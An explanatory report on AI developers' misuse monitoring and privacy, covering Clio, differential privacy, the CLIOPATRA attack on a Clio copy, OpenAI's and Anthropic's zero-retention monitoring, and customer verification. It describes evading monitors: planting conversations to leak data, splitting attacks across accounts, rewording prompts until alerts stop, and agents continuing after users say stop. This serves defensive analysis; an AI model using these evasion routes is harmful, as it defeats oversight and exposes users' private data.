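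In these studies, the results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a problem even when there was none. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

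OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built similar tools. OpenAI's tool removes personal details, sorts conversations under preset labels and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Preset labels are less likely to include private details than free descriptions, but they cannot reveal a use that isn't on the list.

### What a mathematical guarantee would add

Clio's minimum group size is meant to keep individuals from being singled out, but it doesn't limit what a group's summary may contain. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses and other identifying strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, they leaked a planted string in 50 of 52 clusters. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped the leaks, but it also removed 41% of the clusters. The deletion rules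 included the patterns of the planted strings, which made the test easy to pass. Clio doesn't quote conversations, so it should leak much less, but that depends on a model following its instructions.

Differential privacy, by contrast, limits mathematically what any one person's data can reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. An analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results,

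Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When δ is zero, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.04 if ε is 0.04, or 148 if ε is 5. The limit holds regardless of the attacker's skill or prior knowledge. But if each record is one conversation, a person with many conversations gets weaker protection.

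An analysis usually meets the definition by adding random noise to counts. This works poorly for free text, because a sentence can repeat a person's secret in full and there is no obvious way to add a little noise to one. Tamkin and colleagues say they could not offer a formal guarantee because Clio's descriptions are so rich.

Urania, a Google system modelled on Clio, avoids the problem by writing its descriptions from keywords alone. A model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation, the software adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes each cluster from its most common keywords without seeing any conversation. This loses a lot of detail. Urania covered 91% of the topics that a simplified version of Clio found in the same data when no noise was added, 72% at its loosest privacy setting, and 8% at its strictest, where the total ε is still about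 5.

Much stronger privacy guarantees are possible when the groups are large. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with ε no higher than 0.04. It described about 800 clusters averaging roughly 2,600 conversations each, so noise that hid any one conversation barely affected the totals. The clusters covered common uses such as logos and birthday cards. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict guarantees that developers could use for this kind of study.

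A more basic problem, which better software cannot solve, is that differential privacy rules out reliably detecting a single conversation. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm 95% of the time when one particular malicious conversation is in the data, and so stays silent 5% of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, it can stay silent at most 2.72 times as often, or 14% of the time, when that conversation is absent. It would therefore raise a false alarm at least 86% of the time. For an operation of 20 conversations, the factor of 2.72 becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the limit no longer matters in practice, so differential privacy is compatible with finding campaigns.

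### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's protections by attacking a copy on their own machines. They planted conversations meant to join a chosen person's cluster, bring it up to the minimum size and get that person's details into the cluster's description. The targets were artificial medical conversations, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn their illness.

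When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess based on the known facts. The paper's headline figure of 65% counts only answers the attacker could be confident in, and it comes from a copy running on Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not written for. The equivalent figure for Claude was 17%, and it fell to 2% when the data contained 100,000 conversations, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

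The privacy grader scored 98% on ordinary examples but missed every leak that an attacker had deliberately caused. Across four model families, it approved all 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the top mark. Annamalai and colleagues tried the same attack on Urania with ε at 25, which is very weak protection. Only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description.

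Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives three reasons why the company considers planted conversations impractical. Anthropic reveals the period a study covers only afterwards, planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling, and staff check the descriptions before release. The sampling argument is strong. If a study used 1% of conversations, the target's conversation would have a 1% chance of being included, and an attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to submit about 4,900.

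Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They add that malicious users already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba support that point.

Anthropic also had a privacy group at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify people from the clusters in the three outside studies. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The audit is good evidence that an outsider cannot identify users by studying the published clusters alone. It did not test planted conversations, so it does not show that users are protected from the attack.

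### A single careful attacker

Suppose one person uses one account to plan an intrusion into a hospital's network, across 30 conversations worded like routine network administration. If these conversations resemble only each other, they form a cluster with a single account, and Clio deletes the cluster. If they resemble the questions of real administrators, they join a large cluster with a title like "Troubleshoot network access", which accurately describes most of the conversations in it. An analyst would not notice the attacker in either case.

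Clio reports only clusters of conversations above a minimum size, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Raising the minimum protects privacy better but hides more small operations. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Membership in a cluster is not enough to justify action against an account, even if the cluster's title clearly describes misuse. Human reviewers found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. Suspending everyone in a cluster of 1,000 conversations from different people would therefore punish about 30 people for something they had not done, even if the title was right. The title may also be too harsh, since Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst".

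### How Anthropic handles enforcement

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for enforcement, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms.

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group sizes | Yes | No |
| Privacy check on cluster descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results can be linked to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts and, for some studies, the public | A few authorised staff |

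When the safety version finds a suspicious cluster, a small group of authorised reviewers can read the conversations in it and decide whether an account has broken the rules. In 2024, Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on clusters alone. If a research study reveals misuse, the company passes the cluster descriptions and totals to its safety team, which would still have to investigate before acting against anyone.

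Anthropic found the spam network and the resellers with the safety version, but its privacy results are for the research version. Together, these results don't show that one system can both catch abusers and keep staff from seeing anyone's conversations. The safety version has no minimum cluster size, so it can keep small clusters, but it still looks for patterns across many conversations. To catch the hospital attacker, Anthropic would need classifiers that check individual requests or monitoring that flags individual customers.

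Neither version of Clio covers all users. The published research results leave out business customers, and the safety version covers only part of the traffic from Anthropic's own API. In 2024, Anthropic also excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from both versions, so Clio would not have included activity by an attacker using a key stolen from one of them.

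## Misuse monitoring that the developer's staff cannot read

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system that compares a business customer's requests over time without letting the developer's staff read them. OpenAI's system is called Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In both, software searches stored conversations and sends out a short alert when it finds something suspicious, and the customer investigates.

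### What the companies promise

Both companies promise that their employees will not read customers' conversations, but software must still read them to find signs of an attack.

The systems also change what zero data retention (ZDR) means. The conversations are now stored, though not by the developer, as Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) points out about Anthropic's version. This suits a bank that objected to handing its data to another company, but it suits a law firm less well if the firm wanted no record to exist, because a court may order the firm to produce whatever it stores.

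### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August, and the Russian technology site iXBT reports that the rollout began in September. It is for approved business customers and does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI describes roughly these steps:

1. The customer sets up storage on infrastructure it controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option to store the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
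2. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safeguards check it individually.
3. The prompt and response stay in the customer's storage.
4. OpenAI's automated systems examine related conversations together. OpenAI wants them to catch people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, accounts that work together, and AI agents that carry on after their users have told them to stop.
5. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal that contains only a category and a severity.
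6. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and can choose to send OpenAI evidence, for example to appeal.

In its preview and API documentation, OpenAI does not say where the monitoring software runs, how much history the customer has to keep, or how many categories and severities there are. It refers customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper for more detail.

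Where the software runs affects privacy. If it ran inside the customer's network, monitoring would never require sending readable text back to OpenAI. If it ran on OpenAI's servers, the customer would have to send old conversations back for each check and rely on OpenAI to delete its working copies.

OpenAI's staff do see images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images for manual review under every retention arrangement because US law requires developers to report any apparent instances. This narrow exception gives OpenAI no access to conversations about hacking, but if the classifier wrongly flagged an honest customer's images, such as a children's hospital's medical photographs, OpenAI's reviewers would see them.

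### Private Retention

OpenAI can also impose Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off". It can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models after notifying the customer in writing, and keep that customer's conversations in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. Staff may not read the logs unless the law requires it.

OpenAI's API documentation does not specify who holds the keys to the Private Retention logs and refers readers to an appendix of the white paper. The exception for legal requirements suggests that OpenAI can access the text if it has to. If only the customer had the keys, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out a legally required review.

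Private Retention also covers only three of the API's interfaces, so it excludes some services that qualify for ZDR, such as image generation. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests, but it does not say how large the sample is. Sampling protects privacy, but it discards much of the history that cross-request monitoring needs. If the sample were 5%, an attack made up of 20 harmless-looking requests would leave one request in the logs on average, and there would be about an 8% chance of leaving three or more.

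### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had evaluated it privately. A request passes through it as follows:

1. The customer provides storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account and sets the encryption key, the access rules and the audit log. Support for Microsoft's service is still to come.
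2. The customer sends a request, and Anthropic's real-time safeguards check it as before.
3. Anthropic's systems write an encrypted record to the customer's storage and promptly delete their temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
4. Monitoring software scans the stored records for patterns across requests, including attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.
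5. If it finds such a pattern, it creates a Safety Case. This is an alert that contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. It contains no prompts or responses.
6. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case from its storage or through an API, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

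Customers must keep the records for 30 days, the same period as under Anthropic's standard rule, but in their own cloud accounts. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the data. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* does not explain whether a scan lasts 15 minutes or takes place every 15 minutes. The answer affects how long an attacker can work before the first alert.

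Who operates the monitoring software depends on where the customer buys access. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. A bank that already stores its records with Amazon therefore doesn't have to trust another company with them, though it must trust Amazon to run the monitoring properly.

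The customer and Anthropic both receive an alert, but Anthropic does not receive the related conversations. Anthropic's alert matters most when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic was less clear about this alert in September, when it announced that flags would go directly to customers, whose staff would "take it from there".

The customer controls the storage and the key, but its own staff cannot read the sealed records directly, according to Exame. One likely reason is that the records can contain the model's reasoning, which would help anyone trying to copy the model through distillation. Reviewers would need a separate, readable log where they could look up the transcript identifiers. Without one, a company might receive a Safety Case and be unable to tell what it is about.

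### What falls outside EFS

EFS covers requests through the Messages API, Anthropic's main interface for conversations, but not all of the API's features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps files uploaded for later use until they expire or the customer deletes them, and it can keep code execution data for up to 30 days. Anthropic refuses batch jobs and managed-agent sessions under EFS, but warns customers not to rely on the API to block every uncovered feature. An engineer could therefore turn on code execution and send confidential data outside EFS without seeing an error.

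The same page contains a broader exception that lets Anthropic keep flagged content for up to two years, even under a ZDR arrangement. The page lists EFS as a form of ZDR but does not specify whether the exception covers EFS. If it does, Anthropic could hold the conversations that customers most want to keep from it. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners retain no copies after transferring data to the customer, which suggests that the exception does not cover EFS. Anthropic should clarify this, because a bank's lawyers cannot approve the system without knowing whether Anthropic can keep the bank's conversations.

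### The two systems side by side

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are stored | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
| How long | No period in the preview | 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, although its staff cannot read the sealed records |
| Where detection runs | No location in the preview | With the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google-managed services; apparently with Anthropic elsewhere |
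| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case with category, status and transcript identifiers |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata, without conversations |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| Main exceptions | Suspected child abuse images; features that do not qualify for ZDR | Features outside the Messages API; data the law requires Anthropic to keep; possibly flagged content |

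Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have become more similar since August. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said then that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes this as the main difference between them. EFS divides the work much as OpenAI's system does.

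### What stops an employee from reading

The customer's first protection is a contract that forbids the developer's staff from reading its conversations. If an employee reads one anyway, the customer can sue or leave, but only after finding out. Encryption keys, audit logs and attestation can make a breach harder to commit or easier to discover.

An encryption key that the customer controls protects less than it may seem to. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes the general scheme that the company offers for stored data. The customer creates a key in its own cloud account. Software encrypts each piece of data with a separate data key, then encrypts, or "wraps", that data key with the customer's key. To read the data, the software must send a request to the customer's key service to unwrap the data key. The customer can log these requests, replace its key or cut off Anthropic's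 access. If the customer destroys its key, Anthropic cannot recover the data.

This works well against a thief who copies the storage or a curious employee who has no permission to use the key. But the monitoring program has to unwrap data keys regularly, so anyone who controls that program could read the text it decrypts. The customer can withdraw permission, but that also stops the monitoring.

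Audit logs have a similar limit. Suppose a bank's log records that the monitoring program opened 4,000 conversations. The bank can tell that the program ran and whether it opened far more records than usual, but not whether it discarded the conversations after comparing them or also sent a copy somewhere. Someone independent would have to inspect the software and the machines it runs on to find out. OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's announcement do not mention such an inspection.

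A stronger design would run the monitoring program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware-isolated area used in confidential computing. The customer's key service would release keys only after an attestation report showed that the TEE was running the approved program. The TEE would output only alerts in a fixed format. An employee could read the conversations only by breaking the hardware or by getting approval for a program that leaks them.

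On 25 November, OpenAI announced an alpha test of Private Inference, which processes prompts in attested hardware so that OpenAI cannot see them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). This is a separate product from Private Safety Processing, and OpenAI did not mention attestation for the monitoring software in its August preview. The two will eventually have to work together, because if Private Inference hides every prompt from OpenAI, the classifiers and the monitoring program can examine prompts only by running inside protected hardware too.

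Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such mechanisms give stronger guarantees than policy alone and are easier to audit. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because attackers change their methods, so a developer may want to change its detector every week. Each change gives the program a new fingerprint, and somebody has to check the new version before it receives the customer's keys. A customer that approves every update without reading it gains little from attestation. Publishing the detector would let customers check it but would also let attackers study it, so an independent auditor bound to secrecy would probably be better.

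### How much an alert can reveal

The short format of an alert is a protection because it limits how much a dishonest or faulty program could leak. With a hypothetical 20 categories and five severities, OpenAI would have 100 possible signals, each carrying at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A 500-word page takes up about 24,000 bits, so leaking it would take about 3,600 signals. The customer also receives the alerts and would notice thousands of them.

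The protection depends on keeping the format narrow. A sentence of free text could repeat a secret in full, and even a random-looking 128-bit identifier could carry about 19 times as much information as one of these signals. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata, but the description does not list the fields, so it is not enough to do the same calculation for EFS.

A signal can also reveal confidential information without being designed to. If a vaccine company's account produces a severe alert for biological weapons, the developer learns something about the company's research, even if the alert is wrong. Customers should therefore ask how long the developer keeps its signals and who can see them, as well as who can read the conversations.

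### A stolen company key

These systems work best when a criminal has stolen a company's account key. The company wants the misuse to stop, and it knows more than the developer about who uses its account. A sudden burst of security questions at night might come from a thief or from a new team in Singapore, and the company can find out by calling that team. If nobody recognises the traffic, the company can cancel the key.

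Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Anthropic gives this case as a reason for monitoring over time.

The response still has to be fast, since some of the ARTEX attacks took under three hours. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and the customer reads it on Monday, the attack may already be over. OpenAI says it can use a signal to decide on enforcement, so it could suspend the customer's key, but that might also shut down an honest company's service for a weekend. A customer could agree in advance that a severe alert automatically suspends the key involved and leaves its other keys working.

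A thief who has administrator rights in the customer's cloud account as well as the key might delete the history or intercept Safety Cases before the security team sees them. Companies that use EFS should therefore keep the monitoring storage in a separate cloud account that few administrators can reach.

Misuse is harder to detect when attackers use keys from several companies, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report did. Suppose an operation's 20 sessions are divided equally among ten companies' keys, and the software raises an alarm only after finding three suspicious sessions in one company's storage. Each company's storage contains only two, so the alarm never sounds, however good the detector is. Both developers want to detect coordination across accounts, but their announcements do not explain whether the software can compare conversations from different customers.

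Comparing whole conversations across customers would weaken the separation that customers want, because one program would need the keys to several companies' data at the same time. A compromise might be to compare only small derived features, such as a fingerprint of an attacker's tool. But these features would also reveal something about each customer, so the developer would need to limit them as carefully as it limits the alerts.

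### When the customer is the attacker

If a company sets up an account to attack others, the alert goes to the people carrying out the attack. They learn that they need to change their methods, and they can use the transcript identifiers in a Safety Case to find the conversations that gave them away. They could then reword their prompts until the alerts stopped.

Review by the customer is worthless if the attackers are also the customer's security team, as they would be at a front company with three employees. At a bank with 50,000 employees, a dishonest programmer probably has no control over the security team, which will want to investigate. Review there resembles the insider monitoring that banks already do.

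Both companies partly address this problem. Their real-time safeguards can still refuse individual requests, and only approved organisations can use these systems. The developer also receives its own signal, so an attacker who repeatedly tests the monitor leaves a series of alerts. OpenAI can act on the signal without the customer's agreement. Turow said Anthropic's customers decide how to respond to an alert, but did not say what Anthropic does if a customer ignores it or calls it a false alarm.

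OpenAI can also move a customer it suspects of misuse to Safety Retention and have staff read what the classifiers flag, but it must give written notice first. An attacker who receives the notice can stop using the account, and Safety Retention does not give OpenAI access to the earlier conversations in the customer's storage. OpenAI would then have to decide from the categories and severities alone, or ask the police to obtain the records.

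A customer that controls the storage can delete those records, and one that controls the encryption key can make them all unreadable. Anthropic's API already refuses requests for Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings do not satisfy its rule, so Anthropic could probably also refuse service when the storage disappears. Checking that every record is complete is harder than checking a setting. The developer could keep a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record when writing it, and use the fingerprints later to detect missing or altered records without being able to read them.

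Customer-run review keeps sensitive material away from the developer, but its main weakness is that it works only if the customer is honest or has honest people in a position to investigate. The decision about who may use the system therefore matters more than it would if the developer could read the evidence.

### A false alarm nobody at the developer can inspect

A company that tests hospitals' security with their permission might ask a model to examine login systems and look for ways around them, at one hospital after another. If the monitoring software flagged this as a severe cyber threat, an approved reviewer under ordinary retention could read the conversations and perhaps find the hospitals' written permission. Under the new systems, the developer would see the alert but would have to decide whether to suspend the customer without being able to examine its work.

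OpenAI's answer is that the customer can investigate and choose to share information in an appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said little else about false alarms in August. An appeal works for a company that is free to share, but the security tester may have promised its clients secrecy, and a law firm may not be allowed to show anyone the documents that would clear it. Such customers can only describe the evidence, and a dishonest customer can make up an equally convincing description.

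A customer that does share might also leave out the incriminating part or edit the text. The fingerprints that would reveal missing records could also help detect this, because the developer could recalculate the fingerprint of a submitted conversation and check that the text was original. The developer would still need to know which other conversations to ask for. Alternatively, an independent reviewer whom both sides trust, perhaps a law firm with security expertise, could read the evidence and report only a decision.

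Errors are also harder to correct when the developer cannot see them. Anthropic used Clio to find that its classifiers wrongly flagged harmless programming questions about security. EFS gives Anthropic only the customer's report on each case, and Anthropic has promised not to use the data to train its models or classifiers. Anthropic can still count how often customers in each category report a false alarm. But an attacker will always report one, and an overworked security team may do the same to clear its queue, so these counts would overstate how often the software is wrong.

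The work of checking alerts also moves to the customer. Gogia said that ZDR does not remove the work of investigation but only puts it somewhere else. For a rough idea of the amount, take a bank with a million harmless sessions a month and ten minutes' work per alert:

| Share of harmless sessions that cause an alert | Alerts a month | Hours of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 17 | 0.1 |
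| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 10 |

A large bank could probably handle the alerts in the first two rows. A small company facing those in the third would soon stop reading them. Grouping related sessions into one case should greatly reduce the number of alerts, as the base-rate example in the section on retention suggests, but only if the software groups the sessions correctly.

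The companies' announcements do not give enough information to tell which row is realistic. OpenAI's preview, Anthropic's September announcement and the November reports on the EFS beta contain no detection rate, false-alarm rate or independent test. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* observed in September that the system's ability to detect abuse and limit false alarms would need evaluation once it ran on a larger scale. More than 100 companies took part in the system's design, which shows that they found the privacy arrangements acceptable but is not evidence that the software catches attackers.

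The developers could measure this without reading any customer's data. An outside team could open test accounts, mix staged attacks with ordinary work, and record how many attacks triggered an alert, how long each alert took, and how often harmless work triggered one. The team should spread some attacks over several weeks and others over several customers' accounts, because the companies say they need to compare requests in these cases. Participating customers could report how many alerts they received and how many they confirmed. These figures would help customers estimate how many people they need to handle alerts, and help outsiders judge how much safety is lost, if any, when the developer gives up the right to read customers' data.

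## Verifying who the customer is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all check customers before giving them stronger cyber functions. Their checks are much better at establishing who a customer is than whether the customer has permission to break into a particular system.

### Four questions

A check on a customer may try to answer any of four questions:

1. Is this a real person?
2. Which person is it?
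3. Does this person belong to the organisation they name?
4. Is this person authorised to do this task on these systems?

A passport check can confirm a customer's identity, but the developer needs other evidence of where she works and what she is authorized to test. Suppose an applicant says she works for a security firm that a hospital has hired to test its network. She submits a photo of her passport and a selfie, and software compares the faces. If the passport is genuine and the faces match, the developer knows that she is a real person and what her name is. But she may have left the firm last month, or the hospital may have agreed to a test of its website but not of its patient records.

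| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and live selfie | That the person is real, and who they are | Employer and permission |
| Business registration number | That the organisation exists | Whether the applicant works there |
| Login through the organisation's own system | That the organisation treats the person as a member | What the person may test |
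| Written permission from a system's owner | That the owner agreed to the test | Whether the applicant is the tester the owner hired |

An employer can vouch for a customer and still be wrong about who that person is. In 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity and passed a background check and four video interviews. If KnowBe4 had vouched for this employee, an AI developer would have had the correct employer but a false identity.

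The fourth question is the hardest because its answer changes with every task. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. In practice, developers mostly rely on customers' promises. OpenAI's customers, for example, agree to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

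### What applicants have to supply

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, now called Daybreak, has a lower tier (Blue) and a higher tier (Red). Anthropic's scheme has three tiers. Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). The table draws its requirements from OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and the companies' more detailed guides.

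| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Physical government photo ID and, if asked, a selfie; lower tier only | The same; lowest tier only | The program serves organisations |
| Organisations | Official name, address, registration or tax number if asked, and planned use | Name, address, registration number, the applicant's own ID and a description of the work | Google checks their security history and ethical record |
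| Who processes the documents | Persona, an identity-checking company | Persona | Not specified |
| Login | A physical security key for individuals; single sign-on for Red | Multi-factor login, which must resist phishing in the upper two tiers | Phishing-resistant login |
| Resale | Forbidden | Forbidden without separate approval | Forbidden |

Persona checks a company for OpenAI by emailing the contact person on the application form. OpenAI then checks for itself whether the company is eligible and suitable, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains.

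Anthropic asks for the most evidence about the third and fourth questions. A company's in-house attack team (a "red team") must name its leader, show that the company has a serious security program, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids.

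These documents show that somebody probably had permission to do earlier work. They do not show that the next target has agreed to anything.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that the vendor Persona stores the ID and selfie on its own systems. Anthropic can view the records there, for example to consider an appeal, but does not copy the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but neither this page nor OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* gives a retention period. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, one user interprets Persona's terms as allowing it to keep face scans for up to three years. Applicants should be told the period rather than have to infer it from a vendor's terms.

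### After the identity check

A one-time identity check doesn't stop a thief from taking over the account later. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* therefore separates the check at enrolment from the protection at each login.

Hardware-backed login resists phishing because the device's signature covers the website's address. If a criminal lures the user to an imitation site, a signature made there will not work on the real one. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have at least one physical key, and a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager is not enough. It first set a deadline of 1 September for existing members and later extended it to 1 October.

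A physical key doesn't protect software that sends requests automatically, because nobody is there to touch it. Such software usually uses an API key, which works for whoever holds it. Anthropic currently requires customers in its lowest tier to replace these keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys from these customers, and it recommends short-lived credentials that a program gets by proving which system it runs on. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, only from internet addresses that the customer has registered.

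Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, and these rules could shorten such misuse. If keys were replaced weekly, a key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. The gain would be smaller if the thief could return for the new key, which was plausible in this case because the attackers had taken their victims' AI keys from the victims' software suppliers.

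Single sign-on has a similar weakness. The customer's own login system confirms each employee's identity, so the developer depends on how well the customer protects that system. Anthropic describes another ShinyHunters affiliate that took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A token proves that someone has already logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password or the physical key.

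### What banks have learned

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's program with three parts of these rules: a bank ties a real identity to each account, establishes what normal activity on that account looks like, and examines high-risk customers more closely. The developers' identity checks closely resemble the first part, and their access tiers closely resemble the third. The comparison is looser for the second, because a classifier that checks single requests doesn't detect whether a request is unusual for that customer.

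Banks also have legal duties that AI developers lack. American banks generally have to find out who owns a quarter or more of a company that opens an account, keep identity records for five years after the account closes, and report suspicious activity to the government. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published lists of required information do not include a company's owners.

Evidence suggests that anti-money-laundering rules catch little criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of banks' suspicious-transaction reports and that authorities confiscated about 1% of criminal proceeds. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost businesses over a hundred times what authorities recover. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which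 sells compliance services, estimated the worldwide cost to financial firms at $206 billion in 2023.

These estimates probably understate the benefit. Nobody knows how much criminals earn, and the money authorities recover is a poor measure of crimes prevented because the criminal could not open an account. Bank records also help to convict people the police caught in other ways. But the figures are a good reason not to assume that collecting passports will stop many attackers.

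An AI developer can use software to read what a customer asked the model to do, whereas a bank that sees $9,000 move from one account to another has to guess why. But the developer may have less time to detect misuse, because an intruder may need an account for only an afternoon, while a money launderer needs accounts month after month.

Some proposals would move the checks from the model to the computers that run it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of AI computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

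These checks could cover people who run stolen or open weights on rented chips, whom the model's developer cannot monitor. But a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also exempt most of these people, because they would not need many chips.

### Resold access

Customer verification depends on preventing customers from sharing their accounts. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes research by the security company Team Cymru on a large trade in resold access. A reseller collects accounts with several AI developers, connects them to a relay server, and gives customers its own keys. The relay forwards each customer's request under one of the pooled accounts. The developer sees only the relay, so it does not know who sent the request or from which country.

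Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and the count later passed 80,000. They were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them, so closing them one company at a time would be slow. Most ran one of two free programs by the same programmer. The page for the newer program lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access to models through relays, seven sell connections that appear to come from private homes, and two sell accounts. According to Team Cymru, the account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials.

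The researchers could measure the traffic but not read it. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes straight to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. The researchers thought this might come from automated, large-scale querying. Programmers using coding agents would produce a similar pattern, because the agents resend the whole history of a task at every step and get a short reply. Many of the people behind the relays may only want a model that Anthropic doesn't sell in their country, but a criminal can hide among them.

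If 200 people share an account whose owner passed every check, the developer's record of the owner is accurate but contains no information about the other 199. OpenAI therefore lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and Anthropic limits its two upper tiers to 75 and 25 approved users. These limits make large-scale resale harder, but neither stops an approved user from passing on a stranger's requests.

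### False accounts that copy a model

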